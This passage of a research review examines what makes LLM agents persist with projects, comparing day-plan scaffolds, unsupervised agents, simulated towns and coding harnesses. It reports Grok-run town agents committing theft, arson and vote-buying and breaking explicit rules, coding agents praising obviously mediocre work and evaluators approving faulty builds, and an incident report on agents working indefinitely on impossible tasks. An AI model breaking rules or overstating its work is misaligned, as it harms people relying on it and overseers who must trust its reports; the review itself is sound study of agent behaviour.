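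The basic agents write a day plan in the morning. Whenever an activity ends or is interrupted, the program updates the plan, and the model proposes possible next activities and scores them, giving equal weight to their fit with the plan and with the immediate situation. In another version, the agents still write a plan, but the program chooses activities using statistics about what each real person tended to do next and at what time of day. A hybrid version combines the two methods.

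| How the program chooses the next activity | Switches per day, compared with 26.7 for real people | Variation between one person's days (real people: 0.097) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, using plan and situation | 10.8 to 15.0 fewer | 0.043 to 0.064 |
| Statistics about real behavior | 38.0 more | 0.018 |
| Both | 32.3 more | 0.026 |

The agents guided by a model and a plan changed activity about half as often as real people. Over an eight-hour day, they would spend roughly 28 to 38 minutes on an activity before switching, compared with about 17 minutes for people. Each agent's days also resembled one another more than a real person's days do.

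The plan itself may not cause the agents' persistence, since the hybrid agents also used it and switched activities far too often. In the hybrid agents, though, the program took the length of each activity from real data instead of leaving it to the model. The model may simply make activities too long, such as half an hour of uninterrupted typing. Separating these explanations would require agents that chose their own activities without a plan, and the study had no such version. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the quality of the plans and so can't say how much the plans shaped behavior.

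The sample of five people in one office is small. A further test left out one recorded day at a time when preparing the agents, then compared the agents with that day. The plan-guided agents again made too few switches, falling short by 17 to 20 a day. This test used only GPT-5.4-mini, but it makes it less likely that the agents appeared rigid only because they were compared with the same days used to prepare them.

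An agent that rarely switches activities is not necessarily persisting in a project. The label "use computer" covers writing a report, reading the news and starting a different report every ten minutes. A person may leave the desk a dozen times a day and return each time to the same report. This person would count as less steady, measured by switches, than an agent that stays at its keyboard until noon, even if the agent forgets the report over lunch.

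## Agents that run without a day plan

Every agent in the office study chose its activities with a day plan. In several other experiments, a program calls a model repeatedly, gives it a memory and something to act on, and lets it choose what to do. These experiments have no day schedule by default, which largely rules out persistence imposed by a schedule. It is still hard to separate a model's own tendency to return to a project from the effect of notes, memories and repeated calls.

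### Ten cycles and no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." In each cycle, the model could read and write entries in a lasting memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. When the model finished a cycle, the scaffold immediately started the next one with the full message history, which included the model's closing text as a private note to itself.

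Seven of the 18 runs produced projects that continued over several cycles. In one run, o3 began with a survey of how ants find routes. By the fifth cycle it had moved on to "negative pheromones", which would steer simulated ants away from bad paths, and had written pseudocode for them. It worked out the mathematics in cycles six and seven and wrote a Python simulation in cycles eight and nine. It couldn't run the code, so in the tenth cycle it traced the program by reasoning, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

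The o3 agent had no schedule linking its sixth cycle to its fifth. But the text sent to the model contained everything the agent had done so far, and the scaffold used a "reflection and plan" template to pass each cycle's output to the next. The agent's persistence therefore came at least partly from the text carried between cycles. Unlike Eddy, whose prompt already mentioned a composition, the o3 agent had come up with both the project and its next steps.

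It could also have ignored them. In one Gemini 2.5 Pro run, the model predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its stored description of itself. A prediction isn't quite a plan, but in Smallville the scaffold would have carried out a scheduled message regardless of what the model would otherwise have done next.

The amount of written planning doesn't explain which runs had projects. The o3 runs averaged about 500 characters of structured reflection and planning over all ten cycles, and all three produced projects. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 36,000 characters, and none of its runs did. The o3 runs also wrote about 19,000 characters each to memory, so the agents still had plenty of text to draw on for their projects.

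In four of the other eleven runs, the model experimented on itself, and in seven it philosophized about its own nature. Some of these projects also lasted. The Gemini run, for example, spent its last five cycles designing, running and revising its test of self-prediction, so the earlier count of seven long projects may be too low.

### A prompt that calls for exploration

The prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and adds, "you must proactively choose what to explore." A model that did nothing would have disobeyed it, so we can't treat the activity itself as spontaneous. Szeider also says the reflection and planning loops in all 18 runs emerged spontaneously, but the template already provided for them.

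The prompt can't explain the differences between models, because they all received the same one. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three, and Grok 4 did something different each time. If we assigned the seven "project" labels to the 18 runs at random, the chance that any two models would get all six of their runs labeled this way is:

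15 × 12 / 31,824 ≈ 0.006

There are 15 pairs of models, 12 places left for the seventh label, and 31,824 ways to choose seven runs from 18. An instruction to explore also doesn't specify staying with one subject, and might even encourage moving on.

This calculation makes the result look stronger than it is because it treats the runs as independent. Szeider used low-randomness settings, so repeated runs of the same model would tend to resemble each other. The operator also had some influence, particularly on models that sent many messages. Sonnet sent about eight per run and o3 fewer than one.

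After the tenth cycle, Szeider gave each history to all six models, but only asked them to rate how much experience the agent seemed to have. Having each model continue the work would have tested whether Claude Opus would carry on with o3's work on ants or return to philosophy.

### Doing the same task again

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) left less to the model. Their scaffold has a separate step in which the model must propose a task before solving it. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and prompted it to be curious and explore its files. Its conversation history disappeared after each run, but it could save notes to a file.

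Over many unsupervised runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. These are common exercises in training data, and each fits into one run. Nachkov and colleagues describe this behavior but give no counts, though it looks much more like a series of small jobs than a project.

Sometimes the agent proposed the same task again in the next run. This happened when it had not recorded that the task was done, or had saved the result without the task. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

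A better record of the past made the Qwen3-4B agent less repetitive, even without a day plan. A similar note might have been enough to stop Klaus's repeated lunches. The Qwen3-4B agent also needed notes to retain what it learned from people. When a user wanted something more novel, it adjusted its next task but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared.

A scaffold can supply even more of the activity. Some agent programs have routines for idle time or start work on a schedule. An agent that spends a night on tasks from such a routine may look self-directed, but the model may only have worked out how to do the tasks.

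### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave thirteen agents far more time. Each spent 30 hours alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents, all named Eko, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They used text commands to move, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects.

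There was no task, but the scaffold supplied quite a lot:

- It opened each session with the word "Begin". Whenever the model stopped, it sent the reply "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."
- A persona file described Eko as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring.
- The agent kept one memory file for events and another for knowledge. At the start of each session, the prompt included the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of every recorded event.
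- Every hour, the scaffold restarted the conversation and returned the island to its original state. Five minutes earlier, it sent a reminder to update the memory files.

The instructions for the event file said to record what had happened and not to write entries in advance as plans. This makes the study unusually close to a test of model persistence, though an imperfect one, because the knowledge file could contain unfinished work. Agent 9, for example, noted a predicted height for throws from the Spire, the island's highest point, and marked it untested.

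Nothing built on the island survived the hourly reset, so a long project had to be a series of attempts. Agent 1 invented a throw-and-catch game in hour 6 and came back to it in hours 9, 19, 22, 27 and 28, adding greater heights, timing rules and more objects until the game became a kind of juggling. Ten restarts separated hour 9 from hour 19. The notes made the return possible, but the model chose the game again from the many activities they described.

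Agent 10 claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then checked its data and found that the catches had come too quickly to be real. It canceled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Unlike Eddy's schedule, the model kept track of whether it had succeeded, as Cohen and Levesque's theory requires of an agent with an intention.

An agent can succeed late without having persisted. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, agent 9 in hour 2 and agent 11 in hour 30. Agent 11 may have tried for many hours, or it may have started trying late.

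### Twenty-five drawings

Agent 12 had the longest unbroken series, laying out a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it reviewed the list of figures it had already made and chose a new one, such as a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat. An agent with a 90 percent chance of drawing in each session would complete 25 in a row only about 7 percent of the time, so agent 12's chance was probably higher than 90 percent.

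The agent had no stored agenda to keep it drawing, but its list of past figures may have had a similar effect. The list contained no next step, yet a model that reads the names of twenty figures can easily infer that the next item is another figure. This makes it hard to separate carried persistence from model persistence here.

Agent 12 may also have kept drawing partly because a false belief in its notes ruled out the main alternative, climbing mesas. It had recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and added the advice "Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas." Other agents regularly climbed these flat-topped hills by jumping and moving at the same time, but Agent 12 never got onto one.

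Cloos and colleagues tested how much other agents depended on such notes. Agent 2's memory described a technique for making extra cubes by throwing the rock hard. When the researchers erased every mention of it, the average number of five-block towers the agent built in an hour fell from six to two. Its results on three other assigned tasks didn't change. The model was the same, so the skill depended on the text. The researchers didn't try this with projects. Erasing agent 12's list of figures in one copy and its advice against climbing in another would show which of them kept the agent drawing.

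### What kept the agents active

Without the hourly restarts, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing. Some paused even with the restarts. Agent 9, for example, finished a spiral galaxy and then answered several automatic replies with a single dot. Part of the 30 hours of activity therefore came from the restarts, which gave the agents no information about any project. Anthropic's engineers had found their own resets unnecessary with Claude Opus 4.5 on assigned work, but the later Opus 4.7 still benefited from restarts when it had no task to finish.

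Cloos and colleagues tested whether the persona explained the variety of activities by running five more agents without the persona file and with a system prompt that contained little more than the locations of the workspace and the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. However, these agents still had the memory files and automatic replies. The comparison also didn't measure how long agents stuck with a challenge, and an "easily bored" persona might shorten projects.

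The cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu raised a related objection, that the models might only be "trying to abide by the prompt, trying to imitate humans" (quoted from MIT Technology Review in Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing*, 2026). The runs without the persona make it less likely that the models were only following the prompt, though the automatic reply still prompted them to keep going. Whether they were imitating humans matters more for deciding if the behavior is really play than for explaining where the persistence comes from, since a habit learned from human writing is still a tendency of the model.

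Agents running on other models made less use of the island. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, with the same persona and memory files. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing their files. The models ran inside different coding assistants, which may explain part of the difference.

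### Five towns with one scaffold

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, compares five simulated towns that use the same scaffold. Each town had ten agents and the same map, rules, roles and starting resources. In each of four towns, a single model ran all the agents, and the fifth town used a mixture of models. The simulations lasted 15 days.

These agents had no day plan, but they had other sources of direction. Each role came with a "north star", such as building a community with living traditions. The prompt listed the agent's memories, relationships and current needs, and included a call for a "bias toward action". Agents could also keep to-do lists and create routines that carry out regular activities in one call, so a model could impose some persistence on itself.

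| Model | Survivors | Violence, theft and arson | Town government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor; 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout the 15 days | Moderate voting; 12 new articles |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then leveled off | The most voting, often divided; 15 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None after four days | Rose rapidly until the end | Few proposals; no new articles |
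| GPT-5-mini | None | Very little | Some proposals, but no votes |

Fortune (2026) gives a total of 183 crimes for the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They also chose cheaper models, including a version of Grok that doesn't reason before it answers. The table therefore can't be used to rank the companies' best models.

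The GPT-5-mini town is the most useful case for studying persistence. Every agent's prompt included its energy level and a warning in capital letters that it would die at zero. Agents could die only by running out of energy or being voted out, and nobody in this town voted, so its agents must have run out of energy. They failed to keep themselves going even though the prompt included that aim at every turn. Carried persistence thus depends on a model that acts effectively on what it reads, as the Claude and Gemini agents did under the same rules.

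Grok agents broke the explicit rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. The difference could be partly chance, since there were only three Grok agents in one reported mixed run. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model's behavior in one setting, including any tendency to stay with a project, will carry over to another.

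### What the agents discussed and what they did

Much of what agents said in the towns led to no action. Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers in all five towns against records of votes and payments. No bribe went through, and they could confirm only two trades involving votes, in one of which the recipient refunded the money.

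Agents could also propose new tools, write the code and add them to the town's shared collection. Across all five towns, only two such tools appeared, and agents used them nine times in total. The agents in the Claude town passed many proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution, so they did complete legislative work. Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents then obeyed the new articles.

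In the mixed town, the survivors approved the creation of a new agent called Lux. The system marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, and wrote a protocol and a letter of welcome. Their persistence made sense if they trusted the record. As with agent 12's note about jumping, an error in stored information guided the work.

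The mixed town also produced more substantial projects. Lovely, a Claude agent, used 47 separate actions to build a monument to dead agents. On day 12 it published a statistical analysis with four predictions to check later. The analysis cited four earlier papers by agents, including one by Kade, the town's other Claude agent. Akkil and colleagues call this a self-organized research program.

The prompts encouraged both projects. Lovely's role was to preserve the town's shared history, Kade's was to bet publicly on predictions and publish the results, and every agent's prompt called scientific exploration "the richest calling in Emergence World." The agents chose the monument, the statistics and the particular predictions, but the scaffold supplied the general aims and repeated them at every turn. These projects are therefore stronger evidence of carried persistence than of model persistence.

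### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the British nonprofit AI Digest, has followed agents for much longer. One agent's notes include a project from the week of day 349. The agents have computers and a group chat, and work in public on websites, games and other projects. According to the magazine Shaastra, 15 of them were testing a video game they had built together.

Agents that run without a day plan don't always choose their own aims. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a week in which seven agents picked which games to play. The organizers set the overall goal, "Complete as many games as possible in a week", and ran the agents for three hours a day. The agents won no games. The organizers' goal could have kept them playing even if none of them had a lasting interest in any particular game.

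AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes an agent that can resist distraction. The agent wrote an illustrated book of 18 creatures, and it turns down side projects, including studies and an offer to act on another agent's behalf. This resembles Bratman's idea that existing plans filter out competing options. The agent's stored memory includes its working hours (nine to five on weekdays) and a rule to consolidate its notes every 15 to 25 turns. The profile doesn't show whether the agent would turn down the same offers without those notes.

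Claude Opus 4.6 has a "mathematical garden", a web page of about 38,000 lines. The agent's memory includes the file's location, its colors and layout, and a numbered list of more than 40 sections on subjects such as the Mandelbrot set and Penrose tilings. Like agent 12's list of figures, the entry is mostly a record of finished work, but it makes adding another section an obvious next step. The file is also still on the computer, so even without the memory entry the agent might find it and add to it, much as Pengi kicked an ice cube because of where the cube was at that moment. To separate these causes, an experimenter could run one copy of the agent without the memory entry, another without the file and a third without either.

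## Planning scaffolds in long software tasks

Nobody specified what would count as finishing the mathematical garden in the AI Village, so it is impossible to say whether the agent that keeps adding to it has succeeded. Software companies give their coding agents more definite assignments, such as building a game editor. The aim stays the same from the first model call to the last, and someone can open the result to check whether it works and which features are missing.

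Engineers also run ablations to save time and money. Every part of a scaffold uses some of both, so when a new model comes out, they remove parts to find out whether the agent still works without them.

### A plan without a timetable

In March 2026 Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, in which the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes building a scaffold for coding agents and then taking parts of it away. Three agents, all running on Claude, divide the work:

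- The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
- The generator writes the program one feature at a time, in rounds called sprints.
- The evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and scores it. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a report on what went wrong.

Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator exchange files until they agree on the criteria for calling the feature done. One sprint, on a game level editor, had 27 criteria.

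The specification lists what to build but not when, unlike Eddy's day plan, which has him stop composing at five o'clock. Work on a feature ends when the feature passes its tests. Rajasekaran prompted the planner to leave most technical details open, because an early mistake in them would spread to everything built later. Leaving them open makes the specification a partial plan in Bratman's sense.

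Rajasekaran asked both this scaffold and a single agent without a planner or evaluator to build a retro game maker. A later test used a newer model and a simpler scaffold to build a program for composing and mixing music.

| Program | Model | Scaffold | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | Opus 4.5 | Single agent | 20 min | $9 | Game characters didn't respond to the controls |
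| Game maker | Opus 4.5 | Planner, ten sprints, evaluator | 6 hr | $200 | Playable, with rough physics |
| Music program | Opus 4.6 | Planner and evaluator, no sprints | 3 hr 50 min | $124.70 | Working, but far from professional |

Rajasekaran also found that agents confidently praise their own work when it is obviously mediocre, so the single agent may have stopped because it believed it had finished. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, it could have had a persistent goal and dropped it because it falsely believed the game worked. In that case, the evaluator corrects the agent's belief about the work rather than increasing its commitment. The evaluator's prompt needed several rounds of changes, since early versions of the evaluator found real faults and approved the work anyway.

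The two game-making systems also had different goals. The planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, including music and shareable links, which the single agent never attempted. Rajasekaran doesn't report giving the single agent the same specification or an additional $191 to spend.

### Removing the sprints

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting most of it at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran then tried removing one part at a time.

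The sprints were the first part of the scaffold to be removed, when Claude Opus 4.6 became available. This is roughly like keeping Eddy's agenda but no longer splitting his afternoon into hours and quarter-hours. The generator then worked coherently on the music program for more than two hours without the sprints that Opus 4.5 had needed.

Rajasekaran kept the planner because, without it, the generator started building straight from the short request and produced a program with fewer features. The planner therefore helped by expanding the project's scope, which is different from making the agent persist. An agent that sets itself a small project and completes it has persisted as well as one that completes a large project. The planner took only 4.7 minutes and cost $0.46.

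Most of the time and money went into three rounds of building:

| Building round | Time | Cost | What the evaluator found missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 hr 7 min | $71.08 | Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and instruments had no control panels |
| Second | 1 hr 2 min | $36.89 | The record button switched on and off but captured no sound |
| Third | 10.9 min | $5.88 | Not reported |

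The generator twice handed over a program that lacked features in its specification. About 73 of the 200 minutes of building came after the evaluator had returned the work. The first two hours are a good example of carried persistence, since the generator was working from a specification. The rest of the building also depended on a scaffold that checked the result and restarted the generator.

These are one engineer's comparisons on a few builds. The game maker and the music program were different tasks, built with different models, and Rajasekaran gives no figures for Opus 4.6 building the music program with sprints. The drop from six hours to under four therefore doesn't measure how much time the sprints added.

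An experiment on website design shows why changing a plan shouldn't automatically count against an agent. After each evaluation, the generator was prompted to refine its current design or switch to another. By the ninth version of a site for a fictional Dutch museum, the generator had produced a polished dark landing page. In the tenth, it replaced this with a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls, a leap that Rajasekaran hadn't seen from a single attempt. If every abandoned design counted as a lapse, this change would count against the agent even though it was still working on the same assignment.

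### Stopping near the end of the context

The early stopping of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety", is a clearer failure of persistence. *Compaction*, in which a summary replaces the earlier part of the conversation and the same agent carries on, wasn't enough to fix it in Sonnet 4.5. Rajasekaran's team had to use full resets, which clear the context and start a fresh agent with a file describing the current state and the next steps. Resets help because the file lets the fresh agent continue the project while starting far from its context limit.

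With Opus 4.5, compaction was enough, and Rajasekaran ran the whole build as one session. Persistence changed a great deal with the model, so some of it must depend on the model even when the text names the task throughout. A model inclined to stop may do so even if a progress file lists the remaining work.

### When a robot has to follow its plan

Plans may still matter a lot for less capable models. Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, compared four ways of using a plan to control a robot:

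1. With no plan, the model chooses each action from the prompt and what has happened so far.
2. With a passing plan, the model drafts some steps, but the program doesn't store them and the model may draft different ones later.
3. With a stored plan, the steps stay in the text for every later choice, but the model may choose any action.
4. With an enforced plan, the program allows only the action listed for the current step, unless something triggers a new plan.

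They write the rule for the enforced plan as:

π(aₜ | sₜ, P) = 0 for every action aₜ outside A_P(t)

Here π is the probability of choosing action aₜ at step *t*, given the situation sₜ and the plan P. A_P(t) contains the action the plan lists for that step. The formula states imposed persistence precisely. A stored plan without enforcement gives carried persistence. Comparing the two is much like leaving Eddy's schedule in the prompt but turning off its automatic execution.

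In the hardest task, a simulated robot follows a person to an area with a red shelf and memorizes it. After some unrelated requests, the person asks to go back there. Each model made 20 attempts with each kind of plan:

| Model | No plan | Passing plan | Stored plan | Enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30% | 35% | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
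| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 65% | 65% | 70% |

Across all four models, the robot succeeded in 35 of 80 attempts with no plan, 43 with a passing plan, 45 with a stored plan and 54 with an enforced plan. Storing the plan added little beyond drafting it, but enforcing it added more. GPT-4o did equally well with all three kinds of plan, and the two GPT-OSS models gained most from enforcement. This fits Anthropic's experience that stronger models need less structure, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

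Mahmud and colleagues treat the results as indicative because there were so few attempts. Enforcement raised GPT-OSS-120B's successes from 10 to 14 out of 20, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 50.

In 40 further trials, a physical robot using GPT-OSS-120B had to work out where a described facility was and lead the user there. The enforced plan reduced repeated actions from 19.0 to 6.1 percent of all actions. The robot had repeated actions under the original scaffold even though that scaffold kept a record of what it had done, so a note reading "you have had lunch" might not have stopped Klaus from eating lunch again either. Some repeats may have been sensible, such as checking a room again.

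Neither these trials nor Anthropic's builds directly measure *goal drift*, the gradual departure of an agent from its assigned aim. A robot can keep trying to reach the shelf and still fail. When Mahmud and colleagues sorted the failures in another 40 trials on the physical robot, those involving unavailable tools or timeouts fell from 17 to 3 with the enforced plan, while those involving incorrect or invented plans fell from 17 to 10. The larger drop, in tool and timeout failures, has little to do with whether the robot kept to its aim. Mahmud and colleagues also don't report how often a robot with a stored plan departed from it, which would be the most direct measure of how well the models follow their own plans.

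The program makes a new plan for each request in the red-shelf task, even though the task resembles resuming a project after an interruption. It plans the way back after the unrelated requests, so that plan couldn't have preserved the aim while the program handled them.

### Lists that the model writes and consults

In many coding scaffolds, the plan is now a file that the model reads and updates. In Anthropic's earlier scaffold, one agent turned a specification into a task list, and a second built the features one by one and left files for the next session. Ahmed, in *Anthropic's Agent Harness Design Changed How I Think*, describes this scaffold as essentially a set of files, including a progress log and a feature list. The agents need these files because "every new context window is amnesia", as Artem Bredikhin put it in a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness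 Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026).

The Smallville scaffold moves Eddy to his desk at the scheduled time. In a long software task, the scaffold can show the model a to-do list, but the model still has to pick the next item and work on it. Any resulting persistence is carried by text that the model both writes and reads.

The quality of the notes therefore matters. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of two Claude models 14,000 steps into a Pokémon game. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, mostly recording what other characters had said, with two nearly identical files about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files, sorted into folders, and three gym badges. One of these files listed lessons from its failures, such as which wall was solid and how to beat a particular opponent quickly. Opus 4.6 may also be better at Pokémon,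 so the badges can't all be credited to the notes. Still, recording such lessons can keep a model from repeating its mistakes after its context is cleared.

Summaries show a similar difference. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent whatever its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 84 percent. Gong and colleagues found that compressed notes lost most of the facts needed for hard questions about a simulated past. The BrowseComp scores suggest that some models are better at choosing what to keep, though better searching could also explain part of the gain.

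In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ordinary code still does much of this work. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a correction from 13 November for users who approve a plan and then clear the conversation before the agent carries it out. Codex now passes the full plan to the new session and keeps the old session open if the transfer fails. An agent that received only part of its plan might have looked forgetful or uncommitted because of a fault in the program around it.

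Three days earlier, the Codex app had begun to resume interrupted local chats automatically after a crash if they had been active in the past 24 hours and belonged to the same account. For a short time before that, users had to choose between "Resume" and "Keep paused". The model does not decide whether to resume the work in either version.

Codex also has a Goal mode, on by default since May 2026. As Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Goal Mode*, the user states an objective and the agent works until it meets the objective, uses up its budget or reaches a problem it can't solve alone. The first and last conditions resemble success and impossibility, Cohen and Levesque's reasons for dropping a persistent goal. The budget is an added condition for users who pay by the token.

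### A month of office work

The closest parallel to the Smallville day plan is a Microsoft study, *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It created 1,000 simulated computers, each with the files of an invented professional. One agent set objectives that would take a person about a month, and another, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as the computer's owner. Runs averaged more than eight hours and more than 2,000 turns.

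At the start of each week, the work agent writes a plan with timed activities for every day. Each day is a separate session. The agent first reads its activity log, the current state of the computer and any new messages from simulated colleagues. It then carries out the day's activities and records what it did. Every project therefore depends on the log and the files to continue from one day to the next, as Eddy's project depends on his description in Smallville.

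One published example is Margaret Forsythe, a financial advisor in Denver. Her plan for Wednesday, January 7 can be compared with the log:

| Activity | Planned time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with two colleagues | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Call with a new client | 13:00 | 14:00 |
| Writing up the call | After the call | 15:30 |
| Listing a colleague's criticisms of a spreadsheet tool | 15:30 | 17:00 |

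The agent fell an hour behind schedule, and later an hour and a half, but it created both planned documents. It also listed four criticisms, although the plan mentioned three. The agent treated the timetable as directions, which fits Agre and Chapman's idea of plan-as-communication. The Smallville scaffold would have moved Margaret on to the next entry when its time came. One day is only an illustration, and the agent wrote the log itself.

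Margaret's work also accumulates, unlike Eddy's. A typical computer had about 112 files before the simulated month and 197 after it. On Thursday, Margaret's agent is supposed to compare this year's market projections with last year's, and on Friday it is supposed to write a memo based on the comparison. If Thursday's spreadsheet is missing or wrong, Friday's memo will be worse.

All the work agents made weekly plans, so these runs can't show how much the agents would have finished without plans. Ge and colleagues ran them to produce material for improving agents, and they report significantly better results on productivity tests after using it. If developers train models on such records, work habits that first came from a weekly plan could become tendencies of the model, and deleting the plan would no longer remove them.

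### Codex's Persistent mode

OpenAI has also tested a mode in which the agent would look for more work after finishing its assignment. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) quotes an August Wired report, based on Codex's public code, that describes this "Persistent mode". Codex would create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions and continue until the user put it to sleep.

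According to *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), the instructions in the code have the agent wake every one to three minutes during active work, check whether anything needs doing and go back to sleep. It waits longer when progress is slow. Before sleeping, it records its goal, recent status, completion criteria and the time of its next check. The agent would choose that time itself, but a program would have to wake it.

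The mode doesn't appear to have reached users. In early September, it was still disabled on OpenAI's servers, and a spokesperson said the company had no plans to release it soon. Releasebot's entries from 27 October to 18 November don't mention it.

If OpenAI does release it, an agent that worked through the night on tasks it chose would be following instructions to look for such tasks, however self-directed it looked. Agents on the simulated island similarly received automatic replies telling them not to stop. More persistence isn't always better. An OpenAI incident report described in *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* lists working indefinitely on seemingly impossible tasks among four kinds of misaligned behavior. An agent that satisfied Cohen and Levesque's definition would give up once it believed the task was impossible, so an agent that refuses to stop may have failed to recognize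 that the task is impossible.

### From an assignment to Eddy's composition

The coding results are most relevant to whether Eddy still needs his afternoon split into small steps. If Opus 4.6 can build software for two hours from a specification, a similar model could probably keep working on a composition for four hours with only the agenda item to guide it. The quarter-hour steps might then be useful mainly for showing observers details such as Eddy eating a granola bar or walking around the garden.

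Long software tasks provide much less evidence about whether Eddy would choose to compose. The agent building the music program had only one assignment, and developers train such models to complete what users request. Eddy's composition competes with dinner at 5:30, a conversation with his father, and everything else a student might do. The agents on the simulated island ran on Opus 4.7, a later model than the one that built the music program, yet without hourly restarts they became less active after a few hours with no task. A model can be very good at continuing assigned work and still have little tendency to return to a project of its own.

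Rajasekaran's reason for keeping the planner suggests that without a day plan, Eddy might instead write a short tune, judge it finished and spend the rest of the afternoon with friends. An observer would see far less composing than in the original simulation, but Eddy would have completed the smaller project he had set himself.

Researchers could test why Eddy keeps composing by adding two features of coding scaffolds to the simulated town, a file in which his music accumulates and a check on whether the piece meets his course's requirements. They could then count finished bars instead of hours at the desk. In one version, Eddy's description would include the assignment, and in another he would have only an unfinished score in his room and a record of having written it. Neither version would include a schedule. If he kept composing in the first version but not in the second, the assignment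 in his description would probably be why he persisted.
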